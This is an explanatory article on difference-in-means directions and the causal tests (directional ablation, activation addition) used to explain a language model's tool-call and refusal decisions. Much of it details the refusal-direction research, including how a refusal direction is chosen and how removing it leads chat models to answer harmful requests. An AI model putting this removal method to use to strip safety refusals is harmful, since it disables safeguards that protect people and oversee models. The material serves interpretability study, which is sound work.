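# Difference-in-means directions and causal tests for explaining a language model's either-or decisions

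## What the method is and what it is meant to explain

A difference-in-means direction is a vector that researchers compute by running a language model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaging its internal activity over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. They use this vector to explain why a model took one of two possible actions, for example why it refused a request, or why it called a tool instead of answering directly. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining the computations inside them.

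One either-or decision is whether to call a tool, which is a function that a developer describes to the model in the prompt, such as a web search or a calculator. The model can reply in ordinary text or produce a specially formatted line that makes outside software run the function. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave the small open model Qwen3-4B the request "play baby Shark" and a single tool, which set the playback volume. Without intervention, the model replied that it could not play the song. When the researchers added a difference-in-means vector to its internal activity, it called the tool and set the volume to 100.

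In the second run, the added vector made the model call a tool, but the reasoning the model wrote before acting doesn't mention the vector. It says that the user wants a song and the only available function has to do with audio, so the user must want that function. Written reasoning can omit the cause of an action entirely, which is one reason to examine the model's internal activations.

An explanation based on the model's internals would have to pick out a quantity inside the model, show that the request affected it, and show that it determined whether the model made a tool call. It should also identify what the quantity represents. "A tool could serve the request" and "the prompt mentions music" are different explanations, even if both fit this prompt.

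Researchers usually score such behaviour as an either-or decision, though "decision" here does not imply that the model deliberates. The scoring can be coarse. Esakkiraja and colleagues, for example, use "no tool" to cover answering directly, asking for missing information and declining because no tool fits.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, and it revises that list in stages, or layers. The list at one layer and one position is an activation. Within a layer, an attention module moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Neither overwrites what is there. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,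 each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream:

residual stream after layer ℓ = initial encoding of the token + Σ (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to ℓ

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A tool call therefore starts when the model chooses one token over others. Any information in the prompt that affects that choice must have reached the final position by the end of the last layer.

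Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps it in a chat template, which puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call the fixed tokens that follow the request post-instruction tokens, and measure activations there. Because these tokens are the same in every prompt, any difference in their activations between two requests must come from earlier text, carried forward by attention. The model produces the first token of its reply from the last of these positions.

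An activation of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. How far an activation extends along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and moving the activation further along it changes the model's behaviour to match. Researchers look for directions rather than single meaningful numbers because the residual stream has no built-in preferred axes, so rotating the axes leaves the computation unchanged.

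Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts work this way, from a weak version, that some do. Probing and steering experiments support the weak version, but the strong one faces counterexamples, such as features that spread across several interacting subspaces. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Models may also well encode more features than they have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and an edit along one also shifts the activation a little along others.

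### The three steps

Applied to tool calls, the method runs as follows.

1. Compare averages. Collect requests that lead to a tool call and requests that the model answers directly, average the activations over each group, and subtract. If the resulting direction also separates fresh requests, the activations carry information about which outcome is coming.

2. Remove the direction. Take requests that normally lead to a tool call and run the model again, this time setting each activation's component along the direction to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. This is directional ablation. If the calls stop, the direction was necessary for them.

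3. Add the direction. Take requests that the model normally answers directly and add the vector to its activations while it runs. This is activation addition, or steering. If tool calls appear, the direction was sufficient for them.

The second and third steps resemble an old account of causation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) presents the philosopher David Lewis's version, in which one event causally depends on another if it would have happened had the other happened, and would not have happened otherwise. Addition tests the first condition by supplying the supposed cause where it was missing, and ablation tests the second by removing it where it was present.

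Researchers first used differences between activations to steer what a model writes. Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted the activations of two contrasting prompts, such as love and hate, at a chosen layer and added the difference while the model wrote. Rimsky and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs. In an April 2024 blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues framed the idea as two predictions about a single internal feature: erasing it would block refusal, and injecting it would induce refusal. In their paper that June, they called one direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Researchers have since applied the same calculation to other choices. *Tool Calling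 is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to the choice among several tools, with one average per tool.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean in an experiment

In logic, "necessary" and "sufficient" allow no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that if I opened a locked front door in the normal way, I used my key. Opening the door normally without the key even once would refute this statement.

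Experimental biologists use "necessary" and "sufficient" in a weaker sense than logicians do, and the usage in interpretability is much closer to the biologists'. *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) defends this weaker sense. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process, and sufficient if boosting the gene makes the process occur in excess, or at a time or place where it normally would not. Both statements summarise experiments. Calling a gene necessary does not imply that no other gene is necessary, or that the process could never occur without this gene under other conditions. Anderson and Sternberg were replying to two biologists, Yoshihara and Yoshihara, who wanted colleagues to replace the words with "indispensable" and "inducing" because their experimental meanings differ from their logical ones.

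The same gap exists with language models. If removing a direction stops the tool calls, the experiment shows this only for the model, prompts and removal method tested. The model might still call a tool without the direction if the user explicitly named the tool or the conversation were longer. Sufficiency is just as conditional. Anderson and Sternberg point out that no biologist who calls a gene sufficient means it would work without the rest of the organism. Likewise, the effect of adding a direction depends on everything else the model computes from the prompt, including the list of available tools. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, as the behaviour occurring when *only* the component in question is active. Taken literally, this definition excludes activation addition, since the rest of the model keeps running.

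A direction can be necessary for a decision without being sufficient, and vice versa. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with logic gates, for a related technique that copies activations from one run into another. To adapt the example to tool calls, suppose a model calls a tool only when two internal signals are both on, one for "this needs fresh information" and one for "a suitable tool exists". Removing either signal stops the calls, but adding one when both are off doesn't trigger a call. If instead either signal is enough alone, adding one triggers a call, but removing one when both are on changes nothing. Both arrangements can occur in real networks, which sometimes contain backup components that become active when a researcher disables the usual ones. So if removing a direction doesn't change behaviour, that is only weak evidence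 that the direction plays no part.

A successful removal can also mislead, because the direction may only be a precondition for the behavior. Anderson and Sternberg compare fuel with the accelerator pedal: a car stops without either, but only pressing the pedal harder makes it go faster. Some directions may be like fuel. For example, one might track whether the prompt lists any tools. Erasing it could stop every tool call, but it could not explain why the model called a tool for one request and answered another directly when both prompts listed the same tools. Step three helps identify such directions, because adding more of a precondition should have little effect.

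### Mediation

The word "mediated" in the refusal paper's title means that the prompt affects refusal through something inside the model. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought causal mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and they explain it with a medical example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients headaches, those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease that the drug was meant to treat. The part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin is called the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, an internal quantity to the aspirin, and the output to the health outcome. Models are much easier to study than patients in this respect, because a researcher can rerun a model on an identical prompt and change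 a single internal quantity, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the prompt, z is the mediator, and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a tool call. The mediator naturally takes the value z₁. The researcher sets it to z₂, and "do" denotes this intervention.

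What an intervention shows depends on where z₂ comes from. Take two requests to a model with a weather tool: "What is the capital of France?", which it answers directly, and "What is the weather in Paris now?", which leads it to call the tool. A strict test would run the first request with the activation's component along the direction set to its value in the second, and measure how much of the difference in output this reproduces. Directional ablation sets the component to zero instead, and activation addition shifts it by an amount the researcher picks. Mueller and colleagues count zero among the permissible values, so ablation does measure an indirect effect in their sense, but it shows only that the output responds to the component. Whether the request affects the output through the component also depends on how much the request changes the component without intervention.

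### Predicting, controlling and explaining

Writers often do not distinguish between three claims about these directions: that a direction predicts a decision, that it can change the decision, and that it is why the model made that decision.

Prediction is the least demanding standard, because a linear probe, a simple classifier that weights and sums the numbers in an activation, may predict tool calls very well from information that the model doesn't use. Vig and colleagues warn that a representation can hold information by coincidence. If the requests that lead to tool calls also tend to be longer or to name more places, a probe or a difference of averages will also pick up length and place names.

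Testing whether a direction controls a behaviour requires an intervention, and directions that predict the behaviour well do not always pass. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) collects several reports in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best vector for steering it, and calls this the "predict/control discrepancy". One likely reason is that probes tend to pick up correlates that play no causal role.

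Explanation also requires that the outcome of an ordinary run, without intervention, depended on this quantity, and that the quantity represents what the researcher thinks it does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A successful intervention supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the place is *the* refusal mechanism. The added vector may mix several concepts, or may exploit a shortcut that the model's natural computation does not take. Barez and colleagues add that a direction which steers refusal need not be the only structure behind it. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method behind them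 had established. They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

In the volume-tool case, adding the vector produced a tool call, so the vector can control the decision on that prompt. But this doesn't show why the model declined to call a tool in the ordinary run. Perhaps its activations were low along this direction, or perhaps a separate signal encoded the fact that a volume control cannot play songs, and the added vector overpowered that signal.

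It is harder still to determine what a direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and acknowledge that their directions may represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a given refusal depended on a concept of toxicity or on a surface cue that tends to accompany it, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. If the two always occur together in a set of prompts, a direction for either one would pass all three steps.

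## Comparing average activations

If A is the set of requests that lead to a tool call and B is the set that the model answers directly, the difference-in-means vector at layer ℓ and token position i is

r(ℓ, i) = (mean activation over A) − (mean activation over B)

Each combination of layer and position has its own vector. The requests in A do not need to be paired with requests in B. If they are paired, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector.

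Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose that at some layer and position the tool-call requests average (3, 2) and the direct-answer requests average (1, 1). Then

r = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1)

The length of r is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ ≈ (0.894, 0.447), which points the same way and has length 1.

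Arditi and colleagues note that the direction and length of r are both meaningful. The direction gives the proportions in which the averages differ, here twice as much in the first number as in the second. The length is the distance between the averages, which suggests a natural size for an intervention. Adding r to the direct-answer average gives exactly the tool-call average, (3, 2), while adding r̂ gives about (1.89, 1.45), less than halfway there. Removal depends only on the direction.

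Averaging also determines which properties of the prompts end up in the vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the linear representation hypothesis as an equation in which an activation is a sum of features, each contributing its value times a fixed representation vector. Substituting that sum into the formula for r gives

r = Σ (mean value of feature j in A − mean value in B) × (representation vector of feature j)

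With enough prompts, features that are equally common in both groups cancel out, but any feature that differs on average remains in r, even an unintended one such as request length.

### Separating two groups and moving between them

The direction that best separates two groups of activations may differ from the direction along which an activation must move to get from one group to the other. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that researchers use linear probes to look for either one, often without saying which.

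Suppose, in the same example, that request length also shifts the second number by some amount s between −3 and 3, equally in both groups. Tool-call activations are then (3, 2 + s), direct-answer activations are (1, 1 + s), and the averages are the same as before. The best separating direction is (1, 0), because the first number is always 3 for tool calls and 1 for direct answers. The groups overlap along r, since multiplying by (2, 1) and summing gives anything from 5 to 11 for tool calls and from 0 to 6 for direct answers. But r is the right vector to add, because it turns (1, 1 + s) into (3, 2 + s), the activation of a tool-call request of the same length. If we added (2, 0) instead, a classifier that uses only the first number would still label the result a tool call, but the result would be the activation of a tool-call request with a different length.

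Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds a direction that separates two groups of activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that this direction tilts away from a concept's own direction when the concept's direction and another feature's are not perpendicular, even if that feature is unrelated to the labels. They also show that, given unlimited data and the same spread in both groups, logistic regression would find the direction Σ⁻¹r, where r is the difference-in-means direction and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations spread out within the groups. The two methods therefore find the same direction when the spread is equal in every direction.

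The difference-in-means and logistic regression directions are often nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average across layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. Honest and dishonest activations were harder to separate in Qwen, and in such cases logistic regression gains accuracy by using a direction further from the mean difference.

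The choice between the mean difference and logistic regression can matter a lot for interventions. Marks and Tegmark used both methods to compute directions from true and false statements about which country a city is in. They then shifted activations along these directions while the model judged whether Spanish words had the stated English meanings. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones. In Llama-2 13B, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified the translations about equally well. In the larger Llama-2 70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression was slightly better at making the model label true statements false. The advantage of the mean difference therefore depended on the model, and both of these models are old.

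The separating direction is sometimes purer than the mean difference. In the example, the need for a tool might contribute only (2, 0), and the remaining (0, 1) might come from tool-call requests being longer. The activations would be the same, but r would mix the two properties, while the separating direction (1, 0) would isolate the need for a tool. A researcher cannot distinguish these cases from the activations and labels alone, and would have to measure request length or balance it between the groups.

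A third option, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the axis along which the differences between paired prompts vary most. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) explain that PCA keeps only this axis, so it loses the intended concept if something else varies more. The mean difference includes every systematic difference between the prompts, and the incidental ones dilute the concept. They tested both methods by using them to pick the one correct program out of four candidates. The mean difference did better on both benchmarks, though the choice of method explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on one and 3% on the other.

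Schouten and Bloem show how PCA can fail. They read activations at the full stop ending each text, and on three of their nine datasets the top component predicted the correct label only 51–56% of the time, close to chance. A lower-ranked component reached at least 92% on each of the three, so the activations did contain the information. But in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a version of PCA applied to the differences steered models more effectively than the alternatives in the main comparison. The mean difference seems to be a good default whose advantage varies with the task.

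### What theory guarantees

There are mathematical reasons to expect the mean difference to work for interventions. *Representation Surgery* (2024) studies edits that multiply an activation by a matrix and add a vector. It derives the smallest such edit, measured by average squared change, that moves one group so that no linear classifier can distinguish it from the other. This edit only adds the difference in means. In the example, adding (2, 1) to every direct-answer activation makes the two groups coincide. A nonlinear classifier might still tell real groups apart, because the edit matches their averages but not their shapes.

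Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, proved a different result in *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal* (2023), prompted by Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Suppose a later part of the model reads the activation x through a weighted sum, β·x + α. Nobody knows the weights β. Belrose assumes only that this readout, treated as a predictor of the researcher's labels, does better than any constant guess. (The measure of error must be convex and must not penalise moving a prediction towards the correct label, which is true of nearly all the usual ones.)

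It follows that β·r is positive. If it were zero or negative, the average readout would be no higher for tool-call requests than for direct-answer requests, and some constant guess would do at least as well as the readout. Conversely, any weights β with β·r > 0 meet the assumption after suitable rescaling, so the data only narrow β down to half of the space.

Adding r raises every readout in that half, while adding a vector in any other direction lowers some of them. For example, the readout β = (−1, 3) is in that half because β·r = −2 + 3 = 1. Adding r raises this readout by 1, while adding (1, 0), the best separating direction in the earlier example, lowers it by 1. The mean difference is "worst-case optimal" in the sense that, among vectors of a given length, it has the best effect on the least favourable readout consistent with the labels.

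The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size, which could be tiny. It also assumes a linear readout, but the layers after an edit in a language model are nonlinear, so a large enough addition may have quite different effects.

The theorem does not show what the vector represents, because Belrose allows the model to use a concept that only correlates with the labels. For example, if long requests are even slightly more likely to lead to tool calls, a readout of request length can satisfy the assumption, and adding r will raise that readout too. The theorem therefore helps explain why adding r can work even when the researcher has misunderstood what it represents.

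Marks and Tegmark may have found a case of this. They computed the difference in mean activations between texts ending in the most likely next token and texts ending in an unlikely one, using text that made no factual claims. In Llama-2 13B, using this vector to make false translations look true scored 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the vector from true and false statements about cities. They suggest this may be because true translations are also much more probable text, with a correlation of 0.95. On some other datasets, where true statements were not consistently more probable, the same vector classified statements worse than chance.

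### How the refusal study built its contrast

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from three safety benchmarks (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) and 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". For each model, they averaged each set's activations at every layer and post-instruction token, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The two sets also differ in format and style, so the resulting difference would reflect those too.

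They grouped these prompts by what the user asked for, not by what the model did, so a harmful request still counted towards the harmful average if the model complied with it. For tool calls, the equivalent would be grouping requests by whether they need fresh information, even if the model sometimes answers them from memory. A vector built this way reflects a difference between kinds of request. It tracks the decision only to the extent that the model refuses one kind and answers the other.

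The researchers made sure that each model was likely to refuse the harmful validation and test prompts but not the harmless ones. They estimated the probability of refusal, p, by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that usually start the model's refusals. For Gemma, this is the single token "I", as in "I cannot". They converted p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is above zero when p is more than one half. They discarded harmful prompts that scored below zero and harmless prompts that scored above it.

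The filter has a practical justification, since removing a direction can't prevent a refusal if the model wasn't going to refuse. But it excluded harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, which are the prompts where the type of request doesn't match the decision. On the remaining prompts, a vector representing harm and a vector representing refusal could produce the same results.

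### Choosing one vector from many

The calculation yields one candidate direction for each layer at each post-instruction token, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on a validation set of at most 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and chose the one whose removal most reduced the refusal score on harmful prompts.

A candidate direction also had to meet three conditions. Adding it had to raise the average refusal score on harmless prompts above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. It also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might block the word "I" without affecting anything that leads to a refusal.

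Removal and addition are also the interventions that Arditi and colleagues later present as evidence that the direction is necessary and sufficient. They describe the condition on addition as a way to filter out directions that are "not *sufficient* to induce refusal". A selected vector had therefore already passed milder versions of both tests, which makes its later success less surprising.

The researchers ran the final tests on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, and 100 new Alpaca instructions. They scored whole replies as well as the probabilities of the first token. The best of 160 candidates on a few dozen prompts will probably look somewhat better than it is, because of luck, and testing on new prompts corrects for that. The search could have failed, so its success in finding a qualifying vector in all 13 models is a finding about those models.

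Testing the selected vector on new prompts doesn't show that it is typical. The results provide little evidence about the other 159 candidates, or about how often a search of this size would find a working vector if it started from a different set of directions. The search chose the layer and token position based on how well interventions worked there, so they may not be where the model normally decides whether to refuse. The new prompts also came from the same two broad kinds of source as the training prompts and went through the same filter. If the vector represents something that merely accompanies refusal in the training prompts, that feature will probably accompany refusal in the new prompts too.

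Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, object to the reliance on opening tokens, since "I can do that!" would count as a refusal. They instead score each candidate without using the model's output. They remove the candidate on harmful prompts and measure how similar later activations become to those from harmless prompts, then add it on harmless prompts and measure the similarity to those from harmful ones. They select the candidate with the highest combined similarity, again excluding late layers and disruptive vectors. Vectors chosen this way steered refusal about as well as those chosen by the original rule, which makes it less likely that the refusal results come merely from selecting on the refusal score. However, the method still selects candidates by the effects of removing and adding them, and its target is again the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

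The original rule also set a low minimum score for addition, and the selected vectors exceeded it by very different amounts. The table gives the average log-odds of refusal on the validation prompts for five of the 13 models. The last column converts the addition score to a probability.

| Model | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added | Addition score as a probability |
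|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | −7.84 | 0.126 | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | −5.36 | 1.11 | 75% |
| Llama-2 70B | −4.57 | 5.19 | 99.4% |
| Gemma 7B | −12.24 | 6.85 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | −9.72 | 7.68 | 99.95% |

In Gemma 7B, adding the vector made refusal nearly certain on a typical harmless prompt (a score of 6.85). In Llama-3 70B, refusal became only slightly more likely than not (0.126), although removing the vector worked very well. Seven of the 13 models scored below 2. The scores measure refusal after the addition, not the change it caused, so the vector may have moved Llama-3 70B a long way from a very low starting point. Still, the rule counted both 0.126 and 6.85 as evidence of sufficiency.

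## Removing the direction

Directional ablation subtracts the part of an activation x that lies along the difference-in-means direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

The dot product r̂·x is the component of x along the unit vector r̂. Multiplying r̂ by this number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, and subtracting that part from x leaves only the part perpendicular to r̂.

In the two-number example, r̂ ≈ (0.894, 0.447). The tool-call average, (3, 2), has a component of about 3.58 along r̂, so the edit subtracts (3.2, 1.6) and leaves (−0.2, 0.4). The direct-answer average, (1, 1), has a component of about 1.34, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 0.6) and also leaves (−0.2, 0.4).

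The averages now coincide because they differed only along r. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the averages are equal. Any weighted sum of this activation that a later part of the model computes therefore has the same average in both groups. This is guaranteed only at the layer and position that r came from. Elsewhere the averages also differ along other directions, so removing r̂ removes only part of the difference.

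The shared point (−0.2, 0.4) is some distance from the direct-answer average, (1, 1). Removing the direction sets the component along it to zero, which may not be its usual value when the model answers directly.

### Zero and other replacement values

Zero would be the obvious choice if a component of zero meant "no tendency to call a tool", but nothing guarantees this. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that typical activations often lie far from zero. They replace the component with its average over prompts that do not produce the behaviour:

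x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x) + r̂(r̂·μ)

Here μ is the direct-answer average. The extra term adds back (1.2, 0.6), so the tool-call average moves to (1, 1) and the direct-answer average does not change.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all such replacements on one scale. The component's original value is +1, its value on a matching prompt of the opposite kind is −1, and the midpoint is 0. Applied to the average tool-call activation, the scale gives these positions:

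| Component set to | Resulting activation | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Its original value | (3, 2) | +1 |
| The average of both groups | (2, 1.5) | 0 |
| The direct-answer average | (1, 1) | −1 |
| Zero | (−0.2, 0.4) | −2.2 |

In this example, setting the value along the direction to zero overshoots. It moves the tool-call average 1.6 times the distance between the groups and pushes direct-answer requests even further from tool calls. With other numbers, it could fall short. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the data, not the experimenter, determine the size of the change. In their experiments on single neurons in four models judging statements true or false, later components responded almost in proportion to the change between +1 and −1, but the response levelled off beyond −1.

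A researcher can also copy the component from another prompt. The model really produces the copied value, but that value depends on the source prompt. Suppose again that request length shifts the second number by −3 to 3. Copying from different direct-answer requests could then put the average tool-call activation anywhere from −2.2 to +0.2, and at +0.2 it would still be slightly on the tool-call side. Averaging over many source prompts reduces this noise.

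Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can change the output. It can delete information about the prompt, or it can "spoof" the model by inserting misleading information. For example, zeroing the tool-call component might delete the signal that a request needs fresh data, but it might also insert a strong signal that the request doesn't.

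Li and Janson estimated how much spoofing matters by searching for the constant replacement that did the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small, an old model, on completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. They attribute the extra damage from zero and the mean to spoofing. These percentages do not apply to removing a single direction, because Li and Janson replaced the outputs of whole attention heads and MLPs, but they show that the choice of replacement value can account for much of an ablation's effect.

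The value that replaces the component can also determine whether the experiment works. Marshall and colleagues tried to remove refusal from a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. In their example, setting the component to zero made the model produce strings of digits and word fragments, while setting it to the non-refusal average produced coherent text. A test that only looked for refusal phrases would have counted the gibberish as successful removal of refusal.

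### The refusal result

Arditi and colleagues used zero as the replacement value and removed the direction at every layer and token position. They edited the residual stream at the start of each layer and between its attention module and its MLP, so that no component could pass the direction to the next. With this edit, 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters answered the 100 held-out harmful requests, choosing the most probable next token at each step.

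Without the edit, the models refused nearly all of these requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and led the models to produce harmful content. On the smaller validation set, the average log-odds of a refusal opening after removal ranged from −4.2 (Qwen 72B), a probability of about 1.4%, to −14.4 (Gemma 2B).

The researchers scored each reply in two ways. For the refusal score, they searched the reply for any of 12 set phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". For the safety score, they had a separate model, Llama Guard 2, classify the content as safe or unsafe.

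The two scores can disagree in either direction. After the edit, Llama-3 70B was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat and explained that no such evidence exists. This reply contains no refusal phrase, but it is safe. Qwen 72B opened a reply with a standard refusal and then outlined what the user had asked for, so the phrase search counted a refusal and the classifier found harmful content. Neither score measures the decision directly. A model can decline in unusual words, or try to comply and produce something harmless because it lacks the knowledge.

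Removal can change the wording of a refusal without preventing it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing one component of the refusal direction at a late layer of Gemma-2 9B turned some first-person refusals ("I cannot provide instructions") into third-person warnings ("This is a dangerous request"). A phrase search would miss many of these warnings, so the removal would seem to prevent more refusals than it did.

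Tool calls are easier to score because they follow a fixed format, but a broken call, or a reply that describes the right call in prose, raises the same problem. If removing the direction only damages the format, the model stops making valid calls even though whatever led it to choose them remains.

### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on standard benchmarks, because a drop in refusals would be weak evidence about refusal if removing the direction had damaged the models generally. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, ARC covers school science, GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that are easy to get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for five of the 13 models.

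| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | +0.3 | −6.3 | −3.7 |
| Yi 6B | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −5.9 |

On the first three benchmarks, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which dropped 6.3 points on GSM8K. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmark includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Alternatively, the direction may contribute to something broader than refusal, such as caution about doubtful claims. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

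These results make general damage an unlikely explanation for the loss of refusals, but they are weaker evidence that nothing else changed. The benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, and a model could keep both while changing how often it asks for clarification or expresses doubt. The researchers also computed the direction from chat-template tokens but ran these benchmarks without the template, so the scores may not reflect side effects that appear in ordinary chat.

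### Why a successful removal is not yet an explanation

A successful removal shows that the output depends on the component. Here, these models stop refusing these requests when the component is set to zero. There are several reasons why this doesn't establish that the model refused because of this direction, besides the possibility that removing other directions, or even random ones, has a similar effect.

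Removing a direction at every layer and token deletes all its uses. If the tool-call direction also helps the model recognise that a request concerns current events, erasing it from the request's tokens would change how the model understands the request before it chooses between a tool call and a text reply. The calls would stop because the model understood the request differently, even if the direction played no part in the choice itself. Removing the direction at fewer layers can help test for this. In Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers, removing the refusal direction at layers 14 to 17 works roughly as well as removing it at all of them, so the effect in that model probably doesn't depend on disrupting the early layers.

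The edit may also create an activation that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions, including shifts along a mean difference, push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. For example, if they read only the first of our two numbers, changing the second has no effect. In other cases, the edit may activate a pathway that ordinary prompts leave inactive, so that the model gives the answer the researcher predicted but through a mechanism that plays no role in its normal behaviour.

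Such cases are surprisingly hard to detect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure that the pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. This let them tell which interventions succeeded only because of an added pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural activations identified these misleading interventions worse than chance in all four models, because they tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than other interventions did.

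It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on a grammar task. That intervention used optimisation to find a direction that flips the answer, excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Directional ablation involves no such search, so the lower figure may be the better guide, but Liu and Chen did not test ablation.

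*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) combines a distance check with a comparison between token positions. In Gemma 3, the edited activations stayed within the natural range. Edits at the next token position disturbed the activations about as much but did not have the same effect on the model's expressed confidence. General disturbance therefore cannot explain the result, although a hidden pathway at the first position still could.

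The effect of removal also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Arditi and colleagues tested removal on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. Without a system prompt, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests after removal. With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety rules, the figure was 22.6%. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. So the direction was necessary for most of the Llama-2 models' refusals only when the system prompt was absent. Qwen 7B showed no such drop, even when the researchers gave it Llama-2's system prompt.

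Removing a direction can also affect some kinds of refusal more than others. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing a general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced mistaken refusals of harmless ones. Some other categories of refusal persist after the direction is removed.

### Many layers, one direction

A direction computed at one layer may seem to locate the decision there. In 2026 an independent researcher tested this idea on Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, using 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at one layer at a time had the strongest effect at layer 12. The researcher then compared three broader removals:

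- layer 12's direction, removed at every layer
- each layer's own difference-in-means direction, removed at that layer
- the same as the second, but with layer 12 left alone

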